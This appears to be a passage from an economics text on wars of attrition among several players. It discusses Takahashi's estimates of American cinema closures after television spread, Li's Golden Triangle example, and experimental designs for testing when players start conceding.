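The best field evidence for more than two competitors comes from American cinemas, which lost much of their audience to television after 1949. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, extends Fudenberg and Tirole's duopoly model to any number of firms and fits it to the closures between 1949 and 1955. Nearly all cinemas had one screen and mostly fixed costs, so an owner could only stay open or close.

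Each owner privately knows his exit value, which combines what he could earn elsewhere with the fixed costs he would save by closing. Owners with high exit values close first. An owner who is losing money stays open as long as the chance that a rival will close soon, multiplied by the gain from that closure, covers his current loss. This is the same indifference condition as before, except that the loss grows as television spreads.

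When one cinema closes, the others' profits jump, and none of them closes until falling demand has brought the weakest survivor back to breaking even. The war then resumes with one player fewer. Every closure helps all the survivors, so waiting can be worthwhile at every stage, whereas in the three flatmates' fight for one room, the first exit alone won nobody the room.

The solution does resemble Klemperer's argument in that some exits are immediate. With three cinemas in a county, an owner who would lose money even against a single rival closes at once, although he might have survived as the only cinema. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's duopoly, there is at most one symmetric equilibrium when it is possible that every cinema can stay open profitably for ever.

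Takahashi's data cover 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties that had ten or fewer cinemas each in 1949. By 1955, 1,836 of these cinemas had closed. The share that closed was 9.5% in counties with one cinema, 13.7% in those with two and 15.1% in those with three. It kept rising in counties with more cinemas, but by smaller steps. This fits the idea that owners with many rivals give up sooner because they are unlikely to be among the last survivors. The pattern remained when Takahashi used population, income and similar characteristics to predict the number of cinemas, which guards against the possibility that counties with many cinemas were also losing their audiences faster.

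Closures were also often close together. In about 74% of the counties with at least two closures, the first two were less than two years apart. Waiting could cause this by delaying the first closure until near the date of the next, but so could a sudden collapse in local demand. Takahashi allows for both.

The estimated model in Takahashi (2015) puts the average delay in closing at 2.7 years. This delay is measured against the closures that a regulator would have ordered to maximise the industry's total profit, so it is not the length of the war of attrition in the sense used for the reunion or the bedroom. If every owner knew the others' exit values, 96.3% of the delay would remain, because an owner who can still make money has no reason to close for his rivals' benefit. Private information accounts for the other 3.7%, or about 36 days, and for about eight weeks in counties with two cinemas.

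The figure is small because demand was falling, and owners knew that the prize for outlasting a rival was shrinking. When Takahashi simulates the market with television ownership held at its initial level, private information delays closures by just over a year on average, and by 1.8 years where there were two cinemas.

These numbers measure what waiting would cost if the model were right, and they test the model only weakly. Takahashi's data on closures come from a yearbook with no usable list for 1953, so closing dates are known only to within a year or two. A 36-day delay can't be seen in such data. That figure is calculated from the theory and from estimates of how exit values vary.

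The check on the model's fit is also undemanding. In counties with one cinema, the model's simulations matched the actual number of closures 83% of the time, but guessing that the cinema would stay open would have been right more than 90% of the time. In counties with more than five cinemas, the simulations matched 23% of the time.

The study provides no evidence on late activation, because it assumes that every cinema in a county has the same distribution of exit values. Takahashi had incomplete data on seats, addresses and chain ownership, and notes that letting the distribution differ between cinemas would make the equations much harder. Such a model would also need a theory that neither Kambe nor Li provides, since in both their models the first concession ends the war.

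### The Golden Triangle

Li's own example is the Golden Triangle, a drug-trading area near China where Thailand, Laos and Myanmar meet on the Mekong. Each country wants order there but would prefer that a neighbour pay for it. Li attributes the area's crime to the countries' delayed and loose regulation, and notes that Thailand appears to regulate more strictly than the others.

This example illustrates what the model might describe but doesn't test it, because it is only one case and there is no measure of what order is worth to each government or what it would cost. Thailand might act first because it cares more, because it can act more cheaply, or because its neighbours expect it to. It is also unclear whether one country's action ends the war, as the model requires, since strict policing on one side of a border can leave the trade running on the other.

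### Detecting a late start

An experimenter could run the three-player reunion example that illustrated Li's model, with Chloe's value known to be at most 1.5. Participants would draw their values in private, and payoffs would shrink over time, about twice as fast for the participant playing Ben as for the others. Each period would represent a week but could last a few seconds.

Li's solution predicts that Chloe never volunteers in the first five and a half periods, whatever her value. A running clock records only the first concession, and in 78 of every 100 wars Ana or Ben would volunteer before Chloe starts volunteering. Chloe would be the volunteer in only about five. The early periods can still test the prediction, because if she volunteered at a rate of 0.03 per period from the beginning, she would do so before her predicted starting date about six times in 100 wars, rather than never.

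Asking each participant for a stopping time in advance, as Lin did, gives much more data. Chloe's value exceeds the cost in a third of rounds, so 100 rounds yield about 33 stopping times for her, all of which should come after five and a half periods. Since Hörisch and Kirchkamp's participants behaved differently when they named a time in advance, an experimenter should also run some sessions with the clock.

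Late stopping times for Chloe would not be enough to confirm the solution, because people with low values volunteer late anyway. Removing Ben from the group separates the predicted behavior from mere reluctance. Against Ana alone, Chloe has to be active from the start, and with a value of 1.45 she should volunteer after less than one period. With Ben in the group, she should wait nearly seven periods at the same value. A person who was merely reluctant would not respond so strongly to a third player.

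The experimenter needs to rematch the players after each war. *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* found that two players with equal costs who meet repeatedly mostly take turns volunteering. If a group of three took turns, some players would volunteer early and others late for reasons unrelated to activation.

#### The drop in the rate

When Chloe starts, the total concession rate should fall by about a quarter, but this is hard to detect because the total declines throughout the war. Ana's and Ben's rates should fall by half or more, so a test is more likely to detect the change if it measures their rates separately from Chloe's. In 1,000 rounds where players name their stopping times in advance, Ana and Ben together should choose nearly 60 times that fall in the period before Chloe starts and just over 20 that fall in the period after.

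A comparison of the same war with and without Chloe is simpler still, because it needs no estimate of a rate.

| Ana's value | Volunteers after, with Ben only | With Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 periods | 2.3 periods |
| 1.5 | 5.2 periods | 5.5 periods |
| 1.25 | 9 periods | 14 periods |

Chloe's presence should make Ana wait much longer when her value is low but hardly change her wait when it is high. If people simply relaxed whenever the group grew, Ana would wait longer at every value.

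#### Who volunteers at time zero

To test the prediction that at most one player exits instantly, the experimenter has to look at each role over many rounds. Ben should volunteer at time zero in a quarter of the rounds, and Ana and Chloe never should. A laboratory clock makes this harder to observe. Ana initially volunteers at a rate of 0.25 per period, so a clock that ticks seven times per period would record her volunteering on the first tick about 3.5% of the time. Ben's 25% is easy to distinguish from 3.5%, but a small probability of instant exit would not be.

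A sharper test is to raise Ana's highest possible value from 3 to 5 and tell all the players. The solution predicts that Ben will then stop volunteering at time zero and that Ana will start doing so in 14% of rounds. An explanation based only on Ben's impatience would not predict this switch, because nothing about him has changed.

#### Data from outside the laboratory

To test the solution in the field, an investigator would need the date of each concession, the identity of the player who conceded, and many wars between the same kinds of player. University departments that look for a chair every few years might come close to providing such data. The investigator would check whether one kind of member, such as the recently appointed, starts volunteering only after the first few weeks, and whether the others then volunteer at a lower rate.

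A fall in the total rate at which members come forward would be weak evidence for the theory in such data, even though the theory predicts it. Departments with an obvious candidate settle the matter quickly, so those still searching after a month are the ones where everybody is reluctant. The rate across departments would therefore fall even if it stayed constant within each of them. Only a sudden drop that coincides with a new kind of member coming forward would count in favour of the theory.
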